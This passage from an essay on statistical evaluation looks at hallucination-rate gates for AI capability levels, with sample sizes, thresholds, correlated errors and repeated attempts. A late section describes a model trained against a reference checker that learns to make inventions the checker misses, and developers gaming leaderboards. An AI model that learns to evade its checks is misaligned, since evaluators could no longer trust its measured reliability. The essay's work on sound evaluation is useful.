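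Percentiles have a clear meaning and don't require the evaluator to pick an error rate, but they don't show whether a system's error rate is acceptable. If most people do badly at a task, a system can beat 90% of them and still be too unreliable to use. The percentile also depends on the comparison group, since a system might invent fewer references than the typical undergraduate but more than the typical librarian.

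*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) bases levels on what evaluators can demonstrate about an agent's engineering. It rates one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as whether its runs always stop and whether it asks before taking consequential actions. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. The release earns one "stripe" for every 12.5 points of its weighted score, up to seven, but it must also meet the minimum requirements for each level.

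In a trial of the model on 30 public agent repositories, language models acted as judges, with only code and documentation as evidence. The level thresholds decided the results, not the scoring weights. This was partly because a release can't get more than two stripes unless its safety behaviours have been seen in actual runs. There were no runs to examine, so extra points couldn't have raised any release to three. Seventeen releases got one stripe, one got two, and the other twelve had no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

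AgentStripes doesn't measure confabulation, and Naik and colleagues haven't calibrated its settings or validated its levels. They also revised the rules after seeing their first results. Still, the trial suggests that when a scheme combines a weighted score with minimum requirements, its thresholds need scrutiny. People may argue at length about whether hallucination deserves 4 points or 10 when the level depends on where a threshold is set.

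Two of its rules would suit a confabulation gate. One is to grade the evidence separately, so that a Hall@k from a developer's own announcement would count for less than the same figure from an independent test. The other is to report a level as undetermined, with a range, when the evaluator can't check a requirement. In the earlier example, unresolved references leave the system's rate between 4.0% and 7.0%, so under this rule it would neither pass nor fail a 5% gate.

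### What the case for a gate has to assume

Neither preprint sets out a full argument for making confabulation a gate, but one can reconstruct it from what they say about delegation and weak components. It needs four premises:

1. A system with unreliable recall can't do delegated work reliably.
2. Strength in other abilities doesn't make up for this.
3. Evaluators can measure how often a system confabulates.
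4. A threshold on that rate separates systems that differ in a way that matters.

If all four claims are true, a system above the threshold should stay at a lower level whatever its other scores, but some of the claims are better supported than others.

#### Confabulation and delegated work

Chojecki wants his scale to help determine how much people can safely delegate to a system at a given standard of quality. When people delegate work, they don't check every item. The student in the opening example found the two nonexistent papers because she checked all ten. One of Chojecki's proposed software tasks requires an agent to run for thirty days. The agent may write an invented fact into its notes in the first week and build on it for the rest of the run.

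One objection is that inventions do little harm in plenty of delegated work. An agent that drafts product names is supposed to make things up, and one that writes software gets an error message when it calls a function that doesn't exist. The premise therefore applies only to work in which a false item can go unnoticed, such as literature reviews, legal research and record-keeping. It applies much less to software with a good set of tests.

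The gate is most useful where the other tests don't verify individual items. In the supplier example, recall at K ignores inventions. A check that only confirms that references exist would also miss most of the unsupported claims that Fan and colleagues found. Where the other tests do verify items, the gate is close to redundant and faces a harder objection, that it counts the same fault twice. Confabulation that spoils the work should already lower the task scores, and if it doesn't, perhaps it did no harm.

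#### Search as compensation

Fourati argues against compensation by analogy with complex systems, in which the weakest component can limit the whole. He also cites evidence that weak working memory can limit people's reasoning. But in language models, a second component often compensates for poor recall. Search sharply reduced faulty references in Fan and colleagues' tests on research questions, and copying entries from a database eliminated wrong details in Szeider's tests.

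Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of help a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that search hides two separate problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. Looking facts up in a database fixes neither problem, so they turn tools off for the 5% test.

Their reasoning suits their purpose of measuring the abilities of a mind, but it doesn't transfer easily to a scale of what systems can reliably do. Chojecki draws this distinction himself. One axis of his scale rewards tool use, so it would be hard to defend a gate that tests systems without their tools.

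He never says whether the system can use tools when it is tested for the gate. In his multi-day learning test, the system learns new facts and later answers some questions without tools and others with "tool-assisted retrieval", and he scores retrieval with VRP@k. So his limit of 0.05 may look the same as the 5% limit of Hendrycks and colleagues but apply to a test with tools, while theirs applies to a test without them. Fan and colleagues cite a figure of 95.1% for the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-thinking answered correctly with search, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. That would pass a 5% limit, whereas GPT-5 got 0 of the 4 points with tools off.

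If people will use a system with search, its open-book score should decide the level, because it measures the performance they will get. The closed-book score gives some indication of what happens when search fails, but a more direct test is to make search fail on purpose, as Fischer and colleagues did by removing papers from their assistant's library. There is a much stronger case for passing a system that abstains when its tools find nothing than one that guesses, even if their closed-book hallucination rates are the same.

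#### A rate that depends on the test

The earlier sections cast the most doubt on the idea that a system has a single rate that evaluators can measure. GPT-5-mini's rate was 11.4% in one study and 92.6% in another, and even within a single study, unresolved references can leave a wide range of possible rates. A capability level based on a rate that varies this much may reflect the test more than the system.

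Supporters of a gate can reply that it doesn't need a universal rate, just as a driving test needs only a fixed route, a fixed marking scheme and some relation to ordinary driving. Chojecki recommends something similar in his checklist, where he says evaluators should publish the exact items, the scoring, the method for building distractors, and the thresholds. He also wants them to freeze the tests while they compare systems.

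This reply has merit, but it changes what a pass means. A system that passes on famous sleep research has shown a low hallucination rate only on that subject. To say anything broader, the evaluator would need separate results for obscure topics, recent material and questions without an answer, where rates rose in the studies. Averaging all of these results together would again let a strong score hide a weak one, this time inside the gate.

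Developers can also prepare their models for a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train models on data very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. Their own 5% test uses SimpleQA, whose questions and answers have been public since 2024. A gate strengthens the incentive to prepare, because a developer just above the limit can gain a whole level from a small improvement on known questions.

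The AgentStripes trial suggests that levels can be unstable even when the rules don't change. When the language-model judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 releases got the same result, but only 11 of 22 did when Naik and colleagues changed the evidence. A checker that decides whether a reference supports a claim also depends on which passages it is given, as Fischer and colleagues found with their incomplete logs.

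#### Why 5%?

A sharp limit puts 4.9% and 5.1% in different categories, although no user would notice the difference and a short test couldn't detect it. Every pass mark has this problem, and people accept pass marks for bridges and pilots because someone has to decide, but they can usually ask why the mark was set where it was. Neither Chojecki (0.05) nor Hendrycks and colleagues (5%) give a reason for their limits.

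Hendrycks and colleagues base the thresholds for several other tests on human scores. They require 86% on a test of deduction, 87.5% on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, and a word error rate below 5.83% for transcribing clear speech. The hallucination test has no such comparison, even though the definition is about matching a well-educated adult.

The closest evidence in the earlier sections on whether people would pass comes from the third person who answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions for Wei and colleagues. The grader marked 56 of those answers (5.6%) wrong, so this careful worker would have failed a strict 5% limit. Only 13 of the 56 were the person's own errors or incomplete answers, so a fair count gives 1.3%, well under the limit. However, this person could consult sources.

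Without sources, most people would probably not know who scored for the Netherlands in a given match, and would say so. They would pass if the evaluator divides errors by all questions, because someone who answers few questions can't make many errors. If the evaluator counted only attempted answers, the result would depend on how freely they guessed. A limit based on human performance would require people to take the same test under the same conditions, with refusals scored the same way.

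Human performance may not be the right standard. A librarian who gets one reference in twenty wrong affects a few readers, who can go back and ask about it. A system with the same error rate that supplies 100,000 references a day gets 5,000 of them wrong.

The alternative is to work backwards from the harm. If the only benefit of a list is the time it saves, using it unchecked is worthwhile as long as

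hallucination rate < value of the time saved / (k × cost of an unnoticed invention).

Suppose a list of ten references saves a student an hour that she values at $40, and each invented reference she misses costs her $100 in embarrassment and corrections. The list is worth using only if the share of references that are invented and missed stays below a limit of 40/(10 × 100), or 4%. For a lawyer whose hour is worth $400 and who would lose $20,000 over an invented case, the limit is 400/(10 × 20,000), or 0.2%. The lawyer's limit is twenty times lower, though the figures are made up and real costs rarely add up this simply.

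Therefore, no single percentage can define when recall is good enough for delegated work in general. A 5% limit would be slightly too lenient for the student and reckless for the lawyer. Chojecki allows for this by letting each domain tighten his default thresholds over time. A gate that published a limit for each kind of work, with a reason for each, would avoid the objection. But it would lose the appeal of giving every system one level, since the same system could pass for reading lists and fail for court filings.

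## How much testing does a pass require?

To show with 95% confidence that a system invents less than 5% of what it returns, an evaluator needs at least 59 independent items with no inventions among them. A practical gate needs many more items, because even a very good system would often fail a 59-item test that allows no inventions, and because errors in the same list tend to occur together, so the items are not independent.

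### A low score and a low rate

Suppose a system returns 20 references and all of them are real. Its measured hallucination rate is 0%, but a system that invents 5% of its references in the long run would also return 20 real ones in a row 36% of the time (0.95^20). The 0% result is therefore very weak evidence that the system's true rate is below the limit.

If a system's true rate of invention is h, the probability that it returns n independent items with no inventions is (1 − h)^n. For h = 0.05, this is 5.1% at n = 58 and 4.9% at n = 59. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system at or above the 5% limit would pass at most 5% of the time, so a test that allows no errors needs at least 59 items. A test that allows one error needs 93, and one that allows two needs 124.

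A published hallucination rate of 0% can therefore be weak evidence that the true rate is low. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) reports 0% for a research agent whose claims must pass two checks. The test had eight tasks, and one check blocked one of them. The same agent without the checks failed all eight, so the checks probably helped, but finding no hallucinations in eight tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

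Chojecki doesn't give a sample size for his gates. His general rules require at least five tasks in each family, and five clean tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

Many evaluators calculate a margin of error from the normal distribution, as 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) for a measured rate r. When r is 0, the margin is also 0, so 20 clean references would seem to prove that the system never invents anything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which would lower the minimum for a clean test to 52 or 58 items respectively. They consider the exact method, which gives 59, too cautious, but it adds only one to seven items to a gate's test.

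### Allowing for some errors

In a longer test, the evaluator looks for the largest number of errors that a system at the limit would stay within no more than 5% of the time. Out of 500 independent items, a system with a true rate of 5% invents 25 on average. It invents 16 or fewer 3.4% of the time, and 17 or fewer 5.6% of the time. The most that still supports a pass is therefore 16 errors, a measured rate of 3.2%. (The normal approximation would allow 18, and a system at the limit would then pass about 9% of the time.)

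The table gives the chance of passing under three rules. The first simply compares the measured rate with 5%.

| True rate | At most 25 errors in 500 | At most 16 errors in 500 | No errors in 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% | 55% |
| 2% | over 99% | 97% | 30% |
| 3% | 99% | 67% | 17% |
| 4% | 89% | 22% | 9% |
| 5% | 55% | 3% | 5% |
| 6% | 20% | under 1% | 3% |

The first rule passes a system with a true rate of 6% one time in five. The second almost never passes such a system, but it also passes a system with a true rate of 4%, which deserves to pass, only about one time in five. The third rule uses the fewest items and fails nearly half of the systems that invent only 1% of what they return.

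The closer a system is to the limit, the more items the test needs. For an 80% chance of passing, a system with a true rate of 2% needs a test of about 250 items. At 3% it needs about 630, at 4% about 2,700, and at 4.5% about 11,000. A developer who can't pay for thousands of checks therefore needs a system well under the limit.

### Items from one list

These figures assume independent items, but inventions often cluster in the same lists. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

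design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of items per list and ρ is the correlation between items in the same list. If ρ is 0, the items are independent. If ρ is 1, every list is either all real or all invented, and ten items contain no more information than one.

For k = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A test with 100 queries and 1,000 items has an effective size of 1,000/2.8, or about 357. The evaluator could allow 38 errors among the 1,000 items if they were independent, but only about 28 given the smaller effective size. If the evaluator allows 38 anyway, a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% passes about 16% of the time.

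The correlation can be much higher than 0.2. In the earlier example, where a model invents nothing on 90% of queries and half of the items on the rest, ρ is 0.47, the design effect is 5.3, and 1,000 items count as about 190 independent ones.

Studies of references often have this structure. Naser describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had supplied for short literature reviews. Each model wrote one review on each of 42 topics, so a review had seven or eight references on average. If the correlation between references in the same review were 0.2, the 636 references would be equivalent to about 275 independent ones.

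In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks with a formula that accounts for correlations between questions in the same group. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, a design effect of about nine (3.05²). On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so evaluators have to estimate the correlation for each test.

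Repeating the same queries doesn't solve the problem. Topaz and colleagues collected about 14 responses per passage from each model, but each model's rate still depends on the same 69 passages. Miller separates the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the randomness of the answers. Repetition reduces only the second. In his example, answering each question twice removes a third of the total variance, and no number of repetitions removes more than two thirds.

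How much each part matters depends on the task. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 introduction to its statistical guide AI 800-3, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles. On the first set, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others, so adding questions would help most there. On the second set, they were less consistent on each question and their scores varied less between questions, so repeating questions would help more there.

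NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval, because the evaluator might have drawn easier or harder questions. A gate needs accuracy on the wider population, since people will rely on the system for questions that were not in the test.

### Resampling by query

An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole queries, a form of the bootstrap. For a test with 100 queries, the procedure is:

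1. Draw 100 queries at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every list whole and calculate Hall@k for the queries drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the value that 95% of the results fall below as the upper bound, and pass the system if this bound is under 5%.

Keeping each list whole preserves the correlations within it. The method also works with any of the denominators described earlier. Chojecki recommends bootstrap intervals for his ten axes, using blocks of days where results are correlated over time. However, his stated condition for the confabulation gates compares the measured scores directly with the thresholds.

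Resampling fails when a test finds no invented items, because every resample also has none and the upper bound is 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small tests, and that Miller's correction for grouped questions also fails on them. When a test finds no invented items, it is safer to count the lists that contain at least one. The share of invented items can't exceed the share of such lists, so 59 independent queries with clean lists show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%, however strongly items within a list are correlated.

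### Promoting an unfit system or holding back a fit one

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that checks agents' work, defines a gate's false-accept rate as the chance that it passes something defective, and its false-reject rate as the chance that it rejects something sound. It argues that evaluators must publish both. A gate that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless.

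With a fixed number of items, lowering the chance of promoting a bad system raises the chance of holding back a good one. Moving from 25 allowed errors to 16 lowers the chance of promoting a system with a true error rate of 6% from 20% to under 1%, but raises the chance of holding back a system with a true rate of 4% from 11% to 78%. The evaluator could instead fail a system only when the evidence shows that its rate is above 5%. That would allow 33 errors in 500, and a system with a true rate of 7% would pass about 40% of the time. The 16-error limit makes sense for court filings, but for reading lists, holding back a useful system may do more harm than a few extra invented entries.

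Even at 95% confidence, far more than 5% of promoted systems can be unfit. Suppose 100 systems take the 500-item test with 16 allowed errors, and 80 of them have a true error rate just over 5% while the other 20 are at 4%. About three of the 80 and four of the 20 will pass, so roughly 40% of the promoted systems will be unfit.

A more predictive test can let a gate ship more changes, with a smaller share of mistakes among them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulated a gate that shipped each change to a system, rejected it, or left the question open. With a moderately predictive test (R² = 0.6), tightening the permitted error rate from 20% to 5% cut the share of mistakes among shipped changes from 9.7% to 2.5%, but the gate also shipped fewer changes, 7.1% instead of 26.3%. With a highly predictive test (R² = 0.9) and the same 5% limit, the gate shipped 20.3% of changes, and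 only 1.5% of those were mistakes.

#### Requiring both gates

Requiring both gates only matters if the evaluator counts verified and invented items separately, since the VRP@k minimum is otherwise redundant.

A system that is unfit on one measure has to pass the gate it should fail in order to pass both, so its chance of passing both is no higher than its chance of passing that one. If each gate wrongly passes an unfit system at most 5% of the time, the pair does too, and the evaluator doesn't have to adjust for the number of gates. But requiring both gates makes a fit system more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each gate, it has an 81% chance of passing both when the results are independent, and between 80% and 90% otherwise. With all four of Chojecki's requirements, including the two for memory, a fit system with a 90% chance of meeting each would fail about a third of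 the time if the results were independent.

If a system needed to pass only three of the four checks, it could make up for confabulation with a good working memory, and a gate is meant to prevent that. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) analyses rules of this kind and restricts them to tests that are noisy measures of the same quality. Each mandatory requirement needs its own check, which the system must pass in full.

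*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a working release process with five criteria. Without the evidence coverage criterion, the gate would have promoted two builds with severe failures. This supports keeping evidence coverage as a separate criterion, but there were only two builds, and the paper also uses them to explain where it set the threshold. They therefore don't show how well that threshold would catch new failures.

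### More than one attempt

If a system has a chance a of passing a test by luck, its chance of passing at least once in m independent attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true rate of 6%, and tests each on 500 fresh items. If the gate allows 25 errors, each version has a 20% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The developer can announce the version that passed, with a measured rate of 5% or less, although it is no better than the other nine. The stricter limit of 16 errors reduces this risk, but with ten versions at exactly 5%, the chance that at least one passes is still 29%.

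*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that the voting site Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a developer can raise its published score this way even if the underlying models are identical.

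Identical models can get different scores because their answers are partly random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

A single model can also get several attempts. An evaluator who calculates Hall@5, Hall@10 and Hall@20 and publishes whichever is under 5% has given the system three chances to pass. Removing queries that seem unfair after seeing which ones the system failed also gives it extra chances. Each removal may be justified, since answer keys do contain errors, but the evaluator should check the queries the system passed just as carefully.

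If the evaluator knows the number of attempts, they can divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrong pass among them. With ten attempts, each may have only a 0.5% chance of passing a system whose true error rate is at the limit, which lowers the maximum number of errors for a pass from 16 in 500 to 12.

### Leaked questions, familiar checkers and changing databases

If a share c of the test items has leaked and the system answers those perfectly, its measured hallucination rate is (1 − c) × h, where h is its true rate. With 20% of the items leaked, a system with a true rate of 6% measures 4.8%. More testing on the same questions makes this worse because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

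Search can also leak benchmark material to an agent. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three cases: a search may return web addresses that contain the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages with the context of a question, or the answer itself, which the agent then only has to copy. Turning search off would prevent this, but the test would no longer measure the system people use.

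Leaks of this kind may be fairly rare. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts many public benchmarks, cites recent analyses that found about 3% of benchmark questions in public sources and that performance was 15% lower once the leakage was removed. The 15% presumably applies to the leaked questions, since 3% of the questions can't change an overall score that much. If so, the effect on the whole test is about half a percentage point, which only matters for a system close to the limit.

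Training against the checker is harder to detect, because the test questions can be new. Suppose a system's true rate is 8% and a checker with no false alarms catches 85% of inventions. The measured rate is 6.8%, and the system fails. If the developer then trains the model with a reward for each item this checker clears, the model may learn to make inventions that the checker misses. If the checker then catches only half of them, the measured rate is 4%, and the system passes even though its true rate is still 8%. A correction for checker error estimated before this training would not help, because it would still use the 85% sensitivity.

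The databases behind a check also change. In an audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references, with plausible titles and identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. They flagged 18 of the 30 references in one surgical paper. If an index creates entries from the reference lists of published papers, a fabricated reference that fails the check this year could pass it next year. If a search provider drops a source, the model may fill the gap from memory, and the earlier pass would no longer reflect how the system performs.

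### Do the remedies work?

The usual remedies are a fixed protocol, fresh hidden queries, an independent checker, and a new test after each update. Much of the recent writing about them is guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge."

Under a fixed protocol, the evaluator chooses k, the queries, the checker and the pass rule before seeing any results. Chojecki's checklist is meant as a template for this, and he also wants someone independent to recompute key results. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to calculate in advance whether a test has enough items, and to record what they changed between runs, why, and how it affected the results. Such a record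 doesn't prevent repeated attempts, but it lets readers count them, except for any the developer made privately.

Hidden queries remove the most direct form of leakage. In 2026, NIST launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unseen data. AITE doesn't yet offer a confabulation gate, because its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video. The RIKER tests gave some direct evidence that strong models' scores stay stable when the documents and questions are regenerated. It is harder to keep the difficulty constant when writing new questions about real papers.

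Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may still be able to see the queries during the test, and they would then no longer be fresh.

An independent checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the checker used in training. The International Network recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. For a gate, part of that sample should come from items the checker cleared, because any fabrication that the model has learned to get past the checker will be among them.

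A system has to be retested after updates to find out whether a change in the model, its tools or its databases has raised the rate. But each retest adds another chance of a wrong result. A system whose true rate stays at 2% passes the 500-item test 97% of the time, so over twelve monthly retests it has a 27% chance of failing at least once. The protocol should specify what happens after a single failure, such as a larger test on new queries, and apply the same rule to every system.

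### What to state when a system passes

The example below describes an imaginary pass. Its bounds assume a correlation of 0.2 within lists.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version and settings, web search on, date of the test |
| Queries | 200 on sleep research, a third of them on obscure topics, written for this test and hidden from the developer |
| List length and denominator | k = 10, divided by items requested, fixed before the test |
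| Pass condition for an item | The paper exists, the authors and title are right, and it answers the query |
| Checker | Two librarians checked every item separately and agreed on 97% |
| Counts | 1,820 verified, 41 hallucinated, 20 unresolved, 79 real but irrelevant, 40 not returned |
| Hall@10 | 2.1%, or 3.1% if every unresolved item is an invention, with an upper bound of 4.1% in the second case |
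| VRP@10 | 91%, with a lower bound of 89% |
| Gate | Upper bound for Hall@10 under 5% and lower bound for VRP@10 over 85%, with the reason for each limit |
| Earlier attempts | One earlier version failed on different queries, and the bounds don't adjust for this |
| Validity | Until the developer changes the model or its search tool, and for no more than six months |
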